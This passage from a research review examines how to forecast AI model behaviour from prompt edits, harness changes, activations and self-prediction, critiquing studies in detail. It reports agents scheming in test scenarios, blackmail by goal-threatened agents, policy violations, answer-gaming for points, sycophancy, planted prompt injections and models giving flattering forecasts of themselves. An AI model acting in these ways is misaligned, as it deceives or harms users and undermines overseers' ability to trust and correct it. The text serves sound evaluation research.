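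These rates are weak evidence of how often agents scheme in normal use, because Ruan and colleagues kept a scenario only if at least one model had schemed in it. Their automated judge also needs a better test. They report that, against human labels, it had 83% accuracy, 83% precision (the share of flagged runs that humans also considered scheming) and 100% recall (the share of scheming runs that it flagged). All three figures can hold only if the judge flagged every run in the sample, so the comparison can't show how well it recognizes runs without scheming. In the main experiment, it left most runs without a long-term goal unflagged, so the large gap between conditions is probably real.

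Changing the harness can also change measured safety, sometimes by accident. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested six models on four safety benchmarks, first with direct questions and then inside three harness designs. Two designs lowered the average score by 0.8 points, within the study's preset margin of 2. The third, map-reduce, lowered it by 7.3 points. Map-reduce divides a task among several model calls and combines their answers.

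The step that divided the task had dropped the answer options from most of the multiple-choice questions, so the separate calls had to answer open questions. Since the question format alone could move scores by 5 to 20 points, the fall doesn't establish that the models had become less safe. The average also combined changes in opposite directions. On a test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. An engineer who compared the text sent to each call before and after the change could have noticed the missing options, but would have struggled to predict which model would do better without them.

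### Inserted text that lasts or fades

A retrieved document or a tool result may affect only the next step, or it may redirect the whole run. Kaplanski (2026), in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, studied this without tools. He fed GPT-4o-mini its own output for 30 steps, inserted a passage along the way, and clustered the resulting texts by content. He then compared each run with one from the same prompt without the insertion.

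In the null test described earlier, applied here to whole runs, two runs with no insertion ended in different clusters about 35% of the time. When the loop kept a growing transcript and about 40 tokens were inserted, half the runs ended in a different cluster from their controls, only 15 points above that baseline. Longer insertions of up to 400 tokens raised the figure to 67%, 32 points above the baseline.

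To test whether an effect lasted, Kaplanski also checked whether the insertion moved a run out of its original cluster immediately and whether the run was still outside it at the end. How often effects lasted depended heavily on how much text the harness kept. When it kept only the last 12,000 characters, 400-token insertions had a lasting effect in only about 36% of runs, because the inserted text had usually dropped out of the context before the end. When it kept everything, the effect lasted in about 50% of runs with 400-token insertions and 75 to 80% with 1,500-token insertions.

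Changing how much history an agent keeps also changes how long each document and tool result can influence it. Keeping less history would limit the damage from a misleading web page, but the agent would also lose useful information, as Claude Code did when a bug discarded its earlier reasoning.

Kaplanski found an apparent effect that came almost entirely from the harness. In loops where each output replaced the previous text, inserting a passage seemed to redirect nearly every run because it overwrote whatever the model was working on. When he showed the model the same passage for one step without replacing the text, only 12 to 32% of runs switched clusters. The clusters describe what a text is like, not whether it is correct or harmful, so these percentages aren't failure rates for working agents.

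### What a forecast for an agent must specify

For a single response, a configuration and a distribution of inputs are enough to define a behavior rate. For an agent, the rate also depends on what happens during the run:

r(C) = P(Y = 1 | C, S, E, K),

where S is the distribution of starting states, E is the set of tools and how they respond, K is the number of steps allowed and Y is the outcome measured. A comparison of two configurations has to hold S, E, K and Y fixed.

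The starting state includes the files, memory and earlier conversation as well as the request. Anthropic's reasoning bug, for example, depended on that state.

A forecast needs to account for how tools behave as well as what they are called. A search tool that returns yesterday's results, or a payment tool that blocks large transfers, can change what the agent does next. Ruan and colleagues had GPT-4o invent the tool results in their scenarios, so their rates apply to an agent that receives GPT-4o's guesses. Simulated tools are also central to OpenAI's method of testing agents before release.

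The number of steps a test runs for can overturn its conclusion. In Kaplanski's loops with full memory, 1,500-token insertions moved 51% of runs into a new cluster and they were still there at step 30, but 2,000-token insertions did so for only 32%. Larger insertions seemed less likely to have a lasting effect. When he let the runs continue for another 50 steps, a dip that had measured 14 points shrank to 4, which could be due to chance.

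Finally, forecasters have to define the behavior they are predicting. On requests involving arithmetic, Yu and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 attempted a prohibited transfer in 82% of scenarios when the bank blocked such transfers, and completed one in 41% when the bank let them through. A team that counts only completed violations could report half the rate of a team that counts attempts.

The same problem arises with ordinary performance. In the larger of the two harnesses that Bjarnason and colleagues used, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of issues on an average attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and 15.5% all five times. An edit that made the agent more consistent could raise the share solved all five times and lower the share solved at least once without changing the average.

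## Removing prompt segments and reading activations to predict an effect

xAI and Anthropic both used ablation to find the harmful lines in their prompts, but only after users had complained. A developer would prefer to know beforehand what deleting or adding a line will do, without running every candidate prompt. One approach is to fit a formula to past ablations and use it to predict combinations of lines that nobody has run. Another is to read the model's activations once it has processed the prompt, before it writes anything.

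### How to run an ablation

The developer first divides the prompt into segments, such as sentences, lines or whole blocks, and makes a version that lacks one of them or has neutral text in its place. Both versions then run several times on the same inputs. After grading the responses, the developer subtracts one behavior rate from the other:

Δ_i = r(full prompt) − r(full prompt without segment i).

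This is the effect of segment i given everything else in the prompt, so it may not hold when the surrounding text is different.

Deleting a segment also shortens the prompt, which can itself change behavior. *VibeMemBench* (2026), a test of memory systems for coding agents, examined whether instructions left in old transcripts made agents fail. Agents attempted each case four times. Deleting the lines flagged as instructions raised the average number of successes per case by 0.60, while deleting the same number of other lines at random raised it by 0.48, so most of the gain may have come from shortening the text.

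If a prompt contains an instruction twice, removing either copy may change almost nothing, and a developer could wrongly conclude that both are safe to delete. In *Instruction Duplication as an Inference-Time Control Primitive* (2026), the first copy of an instruction gave most of the available improvement and later copies added little.

The effect of removing a segment also depends on the inputs. *PROMPT* (2026) tested the components of a prompt for telling which way a letter E points, as on an eye chart. A prompt with only one component, a decoding rule, came within 2.3 percentage points of the full prompt on all six test items. But in another version of the prompt, removing a block about prohibited reasoning lowered performance on one item and raised it on another.

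Removing the same segment may also affect models differently. In *SudoBench* (2026), a test of how agents handle authorization, removing a repeated mention of the author's identity raised MiMo v2.5 Pro's score by 6.7 points and lowered GPT-5.4's by 11.1. The test had only 45 pairs, so these changes amount to three and five pairs, and the difference between the models could be due to chance.

### Predicting combinations nobody has run

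*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) traces a statement in a model's answer to the sentences in the context that led to it. It does this by fitting a surrogate model, a simple formula that approximates how the language model responds when parts of a given context are removed.

ContextCite divides the context into d segments, usually sentences, and repeatedly deletes a random subset. For each ablation, v_i is 1 if segment i stays and 0 if it goes. The method then computes f(v), the probability that the model produces the original statement, word for word, from what is left. The surrogate is

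log[f(v) / (1 − f(v))] ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d.

The left side is the logit, which can take any value, whereas a probability must stay between 0 and 1. Each weight w_i estimates what segment i contributes. The fitting procedure, LASSO, penalizes large weights and sets many weights to zero, which suits contexts where only a few sentences matter. In one example, 32 ablations were enough for a context of 98 sentences.

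To test the formula, the researchers drew new random ablations, added up the weights of the segments that remained, and computed the rank correlation between these sums and the actual probabilities. They tested two small models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. With 32 ablations, ContextCite matched or beat alternatives such as scoring sentences by their similarity to the answer. It also ranked the planted text first in 90 of 91 cases where instructions planted in a document had taken over Llama-3-8B's answer.

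The held-out ablations were new combinations of the sentences used to fit the surrogate, with the same question and answer. Forecasting the effect of a prompt edit is harder because the surrogate has no weight for a sentence that isn't in the prompt yet, so it can't predict what a new or reworded instruction will do. It also predicts the probability of one exact statement, while a developer wants the rate of a behavior over many inputs.

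A developer could fit the same formula to behavior rates, but measuring each rate would take many runs. Running 32 ablations on 400 conversations each takes 12,800 runs, and a 1% rate measured on 400 conversations still has a standard error of 0.5 percentage points. Running the ablations on a smaller model would take less compute, but *AttriBoT* (2024) found that smaller proxy models gave results less faithful to the target model.

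### When two lines interact

In an invented example, a behavior occurs in 1% of conversations when the prompt contains neither line A nor line B, 2% with only A, 3% with only B and 30% with both. Adding the separate effects to the baseline predicts 1 + 1 + 2 = 4% with both. Adding them on the logit scale, as ContextCite does, predicts 5.9%. The interaction is the part that simple addition misses, which is 30 − 4 = 26 percentage points here.

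Removing each line separately from the full prompt gives a different wrong answer. Removing A lowers the rate from 30% to 3%, and removing B lowers it to 2%, so the lines seem to contribute 27 and 28 points. Those add up to 55 points, but the full prompt's rate is only 30%.

Twenty lines form 190 pairs and 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations. That is too many combinations to test, but removing lines at random can still reveal a large interaction between two of them. Suppose only lines A and B affect the behavior, and a developer runs 400 conversations, keeping each line with a probability of one half. About 100 runs will contain both lines, and about 30 of those will show the behavior, compared with about 6 of the other 300.

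An interaction among five lines is much harder to find, because only about 12 of the 400 runs would contain all five. Longer prompts also have many more pairs (19,900 for 200 lines), and some will look important by chance.

### How large interactions are in practice

Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues (2026), in *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*, tested every combination of three output formats, three personas and three levels of urgency on 164 Python problems. For a prompt that asked GPT-4o-mini for JSON output, gave it an expert persona and stressed the task's importance, adding the separate effects predicted a score of 85.4%, but the actual score was 73.2%. Over eight such combinations, scores fell short of the predictions by an average of 7.6 points for GPT-4o-mini and 4.2 for GPT-4o. The two GPT-4.1 models did slightly better than predicted.

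GPT-4o-mini scored 73.8% with none of the additions, so what Jadhav and colleagues call degradation is mostly a failure to gain as much as predicted. Error in that baseline score, which came from one run per problem, may also explain part of the shortfall. Each prediction equals the sum of three single-addition scores minus twice the baseline, so a baseline 3 points too low would make all eight predictions 6 points too high. The shortfall in all eight combinations is therefore weaker evidence than it seems.

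Other experiments found different results on how much interactions matter. *PRISM* (2026) instructed judge models to give more or less weight to two properties of an answer at once, and the interactions were about a third as large as the separate effects. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) gave GPT-4o combinations of three sales cues, such as scarcity, and replaced any missing cue with neutral filler to keep the length about the same. The results were consistent with the cues' effects simply adding together, but the experiment used only six pairs of products, too few to rule out moderate interactions.

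### Surrogates that include interactions

A surrogate can represent an interaction with a term w_ij v_i v_j, which counts only when segments i and j are both present. In the invented example, this term would be about 1.9 on the logit scale, larger than the separate weights of A (0.7) and B (1.1). It is hard to find the few terms that matter among a huge number of candidates.

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) did this for inputs with about 1,000 segments, assuming that most interactions are negligible. Its surrogate reproduced model outputs up to 20% more faithfully than additive surrogates, which have only single-segment weights. But SPEX needs about 20,000 model runs for an input with 100 segments. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) cut the number of runs about tenfold by fitting decision trees to the results of random ablations. A tree that checks for segment A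 and then for segment B can give A a different effect depending on whether B is present. When tested on 1,000 new ablations of each input, ProxySPEX kept improving with more data after the additive surrogate had leveled off.

ProxySPEX works best when segments that interact also each have an effect on average when the other segments are randomly deleted. Lines A and B meet this condition, because adding A raises the rate by 1 point without B and by 27 points with it, or 14 on average. A line that helped in half the combinations and did equal harm in the other half would be much harder to find. Butler and colleagues checked the condition on 20 inputs from each of two tasks, using small models that aren't chat assistants, so it may not hold for long system prompts.

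Researchers have since applied surrogates of this kind to prompt sensitivity. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) illustrates an interaction with the sentence "He is a green hand", where "green" and "hand" together mean a beginner. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) reports that an input usually has 50 to 150 important interactions, which closely reproduce the model's output when some words are masked. As with ContextCite, the tests cover only masked versions of a known text, so they don't show that the surrogate could predict the effect of new wording.

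### How deeply a system prompt changes activations

Reading activations can take much less compute than sampling, because the model only has to process the prompt, not generate an answer. *The System Prompt Illusion* measured activations in 17 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. It gave each model 100 general questions, with no system prompt and with each of 20 system prompts.

For one question and one layer, let X be the table of activations without the system prompt and Y the table with it. Each has a row for every token and a column for every dimension, and the average of each column is subtracted first. The similarity score, called centered kernel alignment (CKA), is

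CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The score is 1 if the activations are identical, or if one set is a rotated or rescaled copy of the other. The share of modified layers (those scoring below 0.95 on average), called penetration depth, ranged from 3.6% to 68.8% between models and also varied with the kind of prompt. The table gives averages for the 14 smaller models.

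| Kind of prompt | Example | Penetration depth |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | "You are a grumpy old man who hates technology." | 50.3% |
| Format | "Respond only in bullet points. Never use paragraphs." | 44.5% |
| Subject area | "You are a physics professor at MIT." | 26.2% |
| Safety | "Always prioritize user safety." | 7.3% |
| Minimal | "You are a helpful assistant." | 4.9% |

The correlation of 0.761 between depth and behavior is based on only 17 points, one for each model, with depth averaged over all the prompts. The study measured behavioral effect size by how little the wording of a model's answers overlapped from one system prompt to another. So the correlation means that models with larger internal changes also tended to vary their wording more between system prompts.

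This might help a developer guess which model will respond more strongly to system prompts in general. It doesn't help them choose between two prompts for the same model, and the study made no predictions for held-out prompts. The comparison between models is also imprecise. The 95% interval for the correlation would run from about 0.44 to 0.91 if the 17 models were independent, which they probably aren't, since six are different sizes of Qwen 2.5. The p-value reported for the correlation among the 14 smaller models also fits a sample of 11, not 14.

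To check whether the modified layers affect the output, the study used activation patching. It ran each model with a system prompt but replaced the activations in five layers with those recorded without the prompt. It did this for the five layers that had changed most and, separately, for the five that had changed least. It then measured the share of output lines that looked like code on ten programming requests. Replacing the most-changed layers had a clearly larger effect than replacing the least-changed ones in 16 of the 17 models.

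That result is not very surprising, because replacing activations that the prompt had barely changed should do little. It supports the idea that changes in those layers affect the form of an answer, but it doesn't show that greater depth means a larger change in other behavior, such as refusing dangerous requests.

The study also proves a bound on the similarity score. With E = Y − X as the change in activations,

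1 − CKA(X, Y) ≤ 2‖E‖² / ‖XᵀX‖ + smaller terms.

The bound limits how far the similarity score can fall, but it doesn't take the model's output into account. Since E is squared, halving the change in activations cuts the largest possible fall in the score to about a quarter. A small change in activations can therefore leave the score almost the same even if it greatly affects the model's behavior.

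### The claim that safety prompts are shallow

The study argues that safety prompts register in a model's activations but have only a shallow effect on its processing, and that this explains why jailbreaks, messages that get around a model's safeguards, keep working. Safety prompts modified about as few layers as minimal prompts did, but a simple classifier could use the activations at any layer to distinguish the five kinds of prompt, with at least 85% accuracy in the 14 smaller models.

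The choice of questions could explain much of this. One of the safety prompts was "You must always refuse requests related to violence, hacking, or illegal activities," which shouldn't change anything on an ordinary factual question. A fair test would include requests that the prompt tells the model to refuse. Gupta and Tanwisuth's experiment included such requests and found that these instructions shift refusals.

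The study also compared the safety prompts with "You have no restrictions. Answer any question freely." Their similarity scores varied across layers in almost the same way, with an average correlation of 0.997, and the study concludes that they use near-identical pathways. But CKA measures how much the activations changed, not in which direction, so small opposite changes in the same layers would give nearly the same scores. The permissive prompt was also one of the four prompts in the safety category, so the 7.3% average appears to include it, and the classifier didn't have to tell it apart from the restrictive prompts.

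### Persona vectors

A score for overall change doesn't indicate which behavior will change. Persona vectors, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2025, are directions in activation space that each represent one trait, such as sycophancy. As *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) describes the method, researchers instruct a model to show the trait and then to avoid it, record its activations during both sets of responses, and subtract the averages:

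v = (mean activation with the trait) − (mean activation without it).

To forecast the effect of a system prompt, they project the activation a at the prompt's last token onto the vector v, giving s = a·v / ‖v‖. A higher s predicts more of the trait. The last token is a natural choice because it is the only position from which a model can draw on the entire prompt (*PreMaQ*, 2026). *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (Kwon, Mammeri et al., 2026) credits the Anthropic work with showing that activations at this position can predict how strongly a prompt brings out a trait.

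*Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025) used persona vectors to show people what their custom chatbots would be like before they talked to them. The researchers had another model write prompts that called for a trait at levels from 1 to 5, and compared those levels with the scores from Llama-3.2-3B. The requested level explained 73% to 90% of the variation in the scores for five of the eight traits, including empathy and toxicity, but only 34% for hallucination (making things up).

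These figures measure how well the scores matched the requested level, not how the chatbot behaved. The same weakness affects a trial in which 80 people misjudged 11 of 15 traits, because the researchers compared their guesses with the scores, which may themselves be wrong. Karny and colleagues also found that shorter prompts got more extreme scores even when the meaning was the same. This is a serious problem for forecasting the effect of deleting a line, because the deletion also shortens the prompt.

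### Ranking prompts by the behavior they trigger

Kwon and colleagues compared activations with measured behavior for each prompt separately. They fine-tuned two Qwen 2.5 models on bad advice, such as false medical information, with the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" in every training example. This technique, called inoculation prompting, links the bad behavior to that prompt so that the behavior stays rare without it. The smaller model gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time with an empty system prompt and 48.1% of the time with the malicious one.

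Other prompts can bring the behavior back, and this may be hard to predict from their wording. Kwon and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which the prompt "You write secure code" brought it back in a model that had learned from the malicious prompt. A reviewer would expect that prompt to make the model's behavior safer, if it had any effect.

The researchers tested a range of system prompts, comparing the last-token activation under each with the average activation from training. They used separate questions to measure the rate of bad behavior. The rank correlation between activation similarity and this rate was 0.89 in the smaller model and 0.77 in the larger one, compared with 0.67 and 0.51 for text similarity. In a second experiment, where the hidden behavior was writing in capital letters, the correlations were 0.90 and 0.92 for activation similarity and weakly negative for text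 similarity.

These are good results for ranking prompts, but the researchers had planted the behavior and knew which activations to look for. They also chose the layer with the highest correlation, apparently using a separate set of prompts. The prompts ranged from open requests for bad advice to "You are a helpful, honest, and harmless assistant." Ranking 20 versions of one product's prompt that differ by a line each would be harder. A ranking also doesn't show whether the top prompt will cause the behavior in 1% or 30% of conversations.

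### Forecasting the answer's activations

*Context-Answer Metamodels* (He and Jiralerspong, 2026) trained networks to forecast a model's average activation during its answer from its activations while processing the prompt, using up to 500,000 prompts with four sampled answers each. A classifier applied to one network's forecasts predicted behaviors such as deception better than one applied directly to the prompt activations. It did better in all four groups of behavior tested, although some of the gains were small.

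Activations from the older Qwen2.5 were almost as useful for forecasting the answers of Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 as those models' own activations. Much of the predictive information therefore seems to come from the prompt's content, which a reader of the text could also use. *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (2026) found a clearer advantage for the model's own activations when a paraphrase changes its behavior. Those cases are the most relevant to small prompt edits, but in tests, activation-reading tools did not help trained predictors forecast the effects of such edits.

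He and Jiralerspong note that what their forecasting networks learn is also specific to the sampling rule, the chat template (the fixed text that marks who is speaking) and the maximum answer length. A developer who changed one of these would have to test the networks again, and perhaps retrain them, before using them to judge the change.

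## Asking models to predict their own behavior

Asking a model how it would behave takes one short message, without the engineering that surrogates and activation readings need. This makes it tempting when the real situation is hard to set up, such as a long task with live tools.

The developer could be asking the model to predict three different things: a single answer, such as its reply to a particular message; a rate across situations, such as the share of conversations in which it gives in to a user who is wrong; or the effect of an edit, Δ, such as how much a new instruction will change that rate. Skill at one of these doesn't guarantee skill at the others. A model might predict most of its single answers correctly and still be far off about how often it gives in. It might also underestimate a rate by 10 percentage points both before and after an edit, and still predict the effect exactly.

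### Nine evaluations and a frozen test

Blandfort and Pawar mainly tested predictions of how often a behavior occurs. Each of their nine evaluations measures this rate separately under several conditions. Three use multiple-choice questions, with one condition per academic subject, and measure how often a model answers correctly, gives in to pushback, or picks an answer it believes is wrong because that answer earns more points. Two use an airline-booking agent whose users press it to break company policy, and count violations and transfers to a human. The other four cover demographic bias, lying under pressure, use of forbidden tools, and acts such as blackmail by an agent whose goals are threatened.

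Six of the study's twelve model entries are small or mid-sized models. The other six are Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each entered twice, with reasoning off and at low effort.

The pushback evaluation measures how often a model abandons a correct first answer when a user insists that a different option is right. The model answers 20 questions in each subject. If it gets 15 right and abandons 6 of those, its rate is 40%. Blandfort and Pawar described this situation to Llama-3.3-70B and asked how often it would change its answer. It predicted 0% for every subject. A constant forecast can't rank the subjects, so they scored it as a correlation of zero.

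They then showed Llama the exact questions, including the pushback, asked how likely it was to give in on each, and averaged its answers by subject. These forecasts correlated at 0.20 with Llama's measured rates. Using the other models' average measured rate as the forecast, which doesn't require querying Llama, gave a correlation of 0.37.

A rate of 40% measured on 15 answers has a standard error of about 13 percentage points. Blandfort and Pawar computed the highest correlation that such noise allows, or noise ceiling, for each model on each evaluation:

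ceiling = √reliability,

where reliability is the correlation expected between two independent measurements of the same rates. If it is 0.64, a perfect forecaster would score about 0.8. They dropped a combination if its reliability was below 0.5 or the behavior never varied, which left 93 of 108.

The researchers tested fifteen methods, many of them in several wordings, so some would do well by luck. They therefore chose the wordings using one part of the data, wrote down thirteen results they expected, and then scored the rest of the data once. Nine of their expectations were correct, one was partly correct and three were wrong.

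| Basis of the forecast | Mean correlation |
|---|---|
| Description of the situation, asked about itself | 0.04 |
| Same description, asked about AI agents in general | 0.16 |
| The model's own measured history | 0.19 |
| Same history, read by a different model | 0.28 |
| The exact items, asked about itself | 0.24 |
| The exact items, asked about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Other models' exact-item forecasts about themselves | 0.35 |
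| Other models' measured behavior | 0.53 |

### Forecasts that fit other models equally well

Giving models more information improved their forecasts, but asking about "you" instead of AI agents in general did not. When models were given the exact items, the difference between the two questions was within the noise. A model's exact-item forecasts correlated at 0.27 with its own behavior and at 0.25 with that of other models, so they contained some information about AI assistants in general but very little specific to the model answering.

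The different model that read the histories was Claude Sonnet 4, which may simply be better at reading them. To check this, Blandfort and Pawar had each of the six smaller models read every model's history. The readers did no better with their own histories (0.24) than with the others' (0.25).

The 0.53 is not a score that self-prediction has to beat, because it requires running the evaluation on other models. It is more useful for estimating how much there was for a model to know about itself in particular. If r is the correlation between a model's rates and the average of the other models, and c is the noise ceiling, that share is roughly

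1 − (r/c)².

The measure of how much models differ from one another was about 0.04 for correct answers, since models mostly find the same subjects hard. Failing to find self-knowledge there is therefore only weak evidence that models lack it. The measure was about 0.97 for violations of airline policy, but in the agent evaluations the models saw only the opening of each task when they made their forecasts. The weak results there may partly reflect how hard a long interaction is to predict.

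Demographic bias is a better test, because the model could see the whole item and much of its behavior was specific to that model. When it was given the exact items, its forecasts about itself and about AI agents in general both reached 0.26. The self-forecasts added a little information beyond the other models' measured behavior (a partial correlation of 0.15), though a careful reading of the items could also explain that.

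Larger models were not clearly better at predicting their own behavior. On the four evaluations suited to this comparison, the frontier models' self-reports scored 0.02 higher than the smaller models' (95% interval −0.12 to +0.17), so a modest improvement is still possible.

### The flattering bias

Models forecast more flattering rates for themselves than for AI agents in general. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, their forecasts for themselves were 15 percentage points lower when they had only a description and 9 points lower when they had the exact items. For correct answers, their forecasts for themselves were 7 points higher when they had only a description. Blandfort and Pawar added this analysis after seeing the test results, so it is more exploratory than their main comparisons.

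Models also seem to answer the two questions differently. They can respond to "Would you" by stating a policy ("I would not"), but they respond to a question about agents in general by estimating a frequency. In a separate experiment on the development data, 72% of the models' answers about themselves were exactly 0%, compared with 49% when only the subject of the question changed. Explaining how the measurement worked sometimes made this worse. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's average forecast for choosing a wrong answer to earn points fell from 75% to 0% once the question spelled out the behavior.

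Blandfort and Pawar recommend asking models how agents in general would behave because the forecasts are less biased on average than when models are asked about themselves, but the errors were no smaller. Given only a description, models missed the measured rate by an average of 27 points when asked about agents in general and 25 points when asked about themselves. For choosing wrong answers to earn points, they put their own rates 2 points too low and the rate for agents in general 31 points too high.

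The results also exclude Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 on the blackmail evaluation, because neither model ever took the harmful action, which left no variation to predict. A prediction of 0% would have been correct for both, but it would still have been poor evidence, because models that did take such actions often gave the same answer.

### Test scenarios written from a description

A developer can also have another model write scenarios that fit the description and run the target model on them, instead of asking for a prediction. In Blandfort and Pawar's version, GPT-5.5 wrote 25 scripts per condition for most evaluations. The target model went through each script twice, and a grader counted how often the behavior appeared. This was their most expensive method, and its mean correlation was only 0.14. Giving GPT-5.5 real test items as examples did not help (0.11).

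The exception was the blackmail evaluation, where scenarios written from a description alone scored 0.56 and those written with the real items as examples scored 0.27. With examples, GPT-5.5 copied the format of an email inbox but rarely recreated the pressure that led models to misbehave. In one scenario, an agent can let a person die. Models behaved well in nearly all the imitations of it, although their rates of harm in the original reached 85%. A developer writing tests for a new prompt could make the same mistake, since a scenario that looks realistic can still lack the detail that triggers the behavior.

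### The test for privileged access

Privileged access is information about a model that the model itself can use but an outside observer with the same records of its behavior cannot. A fair test must therefore give the observer those records. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained two models on the same 30,000 or so examples of the first model's behavior, then compared how well each predicted that model's behavior on new kinds of task. If both rely only on these examples, the first model should have no consistent advantage.

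Each question concerned one property of a short answer. For example, a model that would complete "Early in 1931, the" with "Kingdom of Nejd" should predict "i" as the second character of its response. The models had to reply without writing out any reasoning, so they couldn't write the completion and then inspect it.

Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behavior correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, trained on the same records of Llama's behavior, predicted it correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o also predicted itself better than Llama predicted it, at 49.4% to 36.6%, so the advantage can't be explained by one model being better at the task. GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama leveled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples, so more data did not close the gap. Without training, the models predicted themselves about as well as a rule that always gives the most common answer.

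The advantage did not extend to every behavior. Models failed to predict properties of long responses, such as the sentiment of a film review they would write. Binder and colleagues also trained Llama and GPT-4o to predict whether Llama would change an answer after the user asked "Are you sure?" Llama was right 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o 76.5%, where guessing would give 50%. Both models had learned from the records of Llama's answers, but Llama had no privileged access to its own behavior.

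These two results explain why later papers seem to disagree about what the experiment found. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) cites its finding that models have a self-prediction advantage. Karvonen and colleagues, who found no such advantage in models trained on the outcomes of prompt edits, cite its finding that models have no privileged access to whether a hint changes their answer. Both descriptions are correct, but the second is closer to a developer's problem, because a hint or a follow-up message is a change to the context.

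Researchers also dispute what the advantage on short answers means. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) points out that differences in training may give a model an advantage on its own outputs without any introspection. Llama, for instance, already had the habits that GPT-4o had to learn from examples. *Emergent Introspective Awareness* attributes the advantage to concepts the models have learned and does not take it as evidence that they are aware of their own processing. A later comparison, *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026), found no consistent advantage. How well Llama and Qwen explained a model's behavior depended at least as much on general ability as on whether the behavior was their own.

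In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) propose a stricter standard, under which a model introspects only if its method of learning about its own state is more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same or less computation. They had four models write a sentence and judge whether their own sampling temperature was high or low. The models were no more accurate than chance, and no better than other models judging the same sentences. When told to write a "crazy" sentence, they nearly always answered "high", whatever the actual setting.

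By that standard, predicting one short answer is rarely useful, since an outsider can run the model and see the answer. Binder and colleagues make the same point about their own tasks.

### Training a model on its own record

Records of a model's past behavior improve its forecasts, but training the model on these records can change the behavior it is learning to predict, because it changes the weights that determine behavior. The model learns to report how it behaved before training, so its reports are accurate only to the extent that its behavior has stayed the same. The developer can measure the new behavior and train again, but that may change the behavior again.

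Blandfort and Pawar trained four models to predict a simple tendency of their own, which was how much more often a model affirms a described behavior when the affirmative answer is "yes" than when it is "no". All four became better at predicting this gap, but the training also changed the gap by an average of 4 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model.

After training, Qwen2.5-72B's forecasts correlated more strongly with its old behavior (0.95) than with its new behavior (0.85), as one would expect if it had learned an outdated record. Blandfort and Pawar describe Llama-3.3-70B, whose behavior changed most, in the same way. Their figures fit that description less well, because Llama's forecasts correlated more strongly with its new behavior (0.93) than with its old behavior (0.74).

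Improvement in a model's self-reports can be misleading. After training, Llama's self-reports about demographic bias improved by 0.22 in correlation, but forecasts of Llama based on other models' behavior also improved, by 0.13, because training had made Llama more typical and therefore easier for anyone to predict.

Predictions of single answers may keep up with changes better. Binder and colleagues trained GPT-4o to predict its own behavior, then trained it further on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no questions about its own behavior. On prompts where its answers had changed, it predicted the new answer 35.4% of the time and the old one 21.7%.

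But this skill did not carry over to predicting how often the model behaves a certain way. When Blandfort and Pawar repeated Binder and colleagues' training on Llama-3.3-70B, the model's accuracy at predicting its single answers rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, while the correlation between its self-reports and its behavior rates only rose from 0.18 to 0.19. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that training can teach a model to report what it computes about its next answer while processing the prompt, but that no single computation contains a rate across hundreds of situations. This is plausible, but they did not test it directly.

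### Explanations and predictions without training

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) present the best evidence that models' explanations of their own decisions are informative. They gave 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, yes-or-no cases such as whether a patient has heart disease. Each model gave an answer and an explanation. Five other models then predicted that model's answer to a similar case that differed in one or two details, first without the explanation and then with it.

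The researchers scored an explanation by the share of possible improvement it delivered:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If an explanation raises accuracy from 75% to 82%, it adds 7 of the 25 possible percentage points, a gain of 28%. Explanations raised accuracy for all 18 models, by 4 to 11 percentage points, and the gains measured this way ranged from 11% to 37%.

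To test for privileged access, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The original explanations produced larger gains for all five model families, by 1.7 to 4.3 points. For the GPT-5 models, the gain was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with the substitutes. A model's own explanations therefore have a small advantage, but another model's provide about nine-tenths of the benefit. This agrees fairly well with Blandfort and Pawar, who also found that most of the useful information was generic.

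For between 5% and 15% of explanations, all five predictors were wrong. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women. Its explanation was that it would avoid intervening when the numbers were equal. When the men and women swapped places, it chose to swerve into the men. Random variation in the model's answers explains some of these failures, but repeated runs of two models suggested that it doesn't explain most of them.

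These were short yes-or-no cases in which the models had no obvious reason to misreport. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a more skeptical position paper, argues that tests of explanations should allow for variation between runs. It also cites evidence that asking for an explanation can lower a model's performance. Adding this request changes the prompt, so the developer may be studying slightly different behavior from what the model would show without it.

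Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, tested self-prediction without special training. In one task, a model had to name a particular word among the first ten of its upcoming response. In another, it had to predict, without reasoning first, which option it would choose in an ethical dilemma after reasoning at length. Two further tasks involved inferring inputs from outputs, such as picking which of five questions had produced a response. Across the full set of tasks, models scored higher when predicting themselves than other models did, on average, when predicting them (p = 0.021).

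This result is encouraging because Binder and colleagues found little self-prediction without training. But similarity could still explain the result, since a model resembles itself more than it resembles other models.

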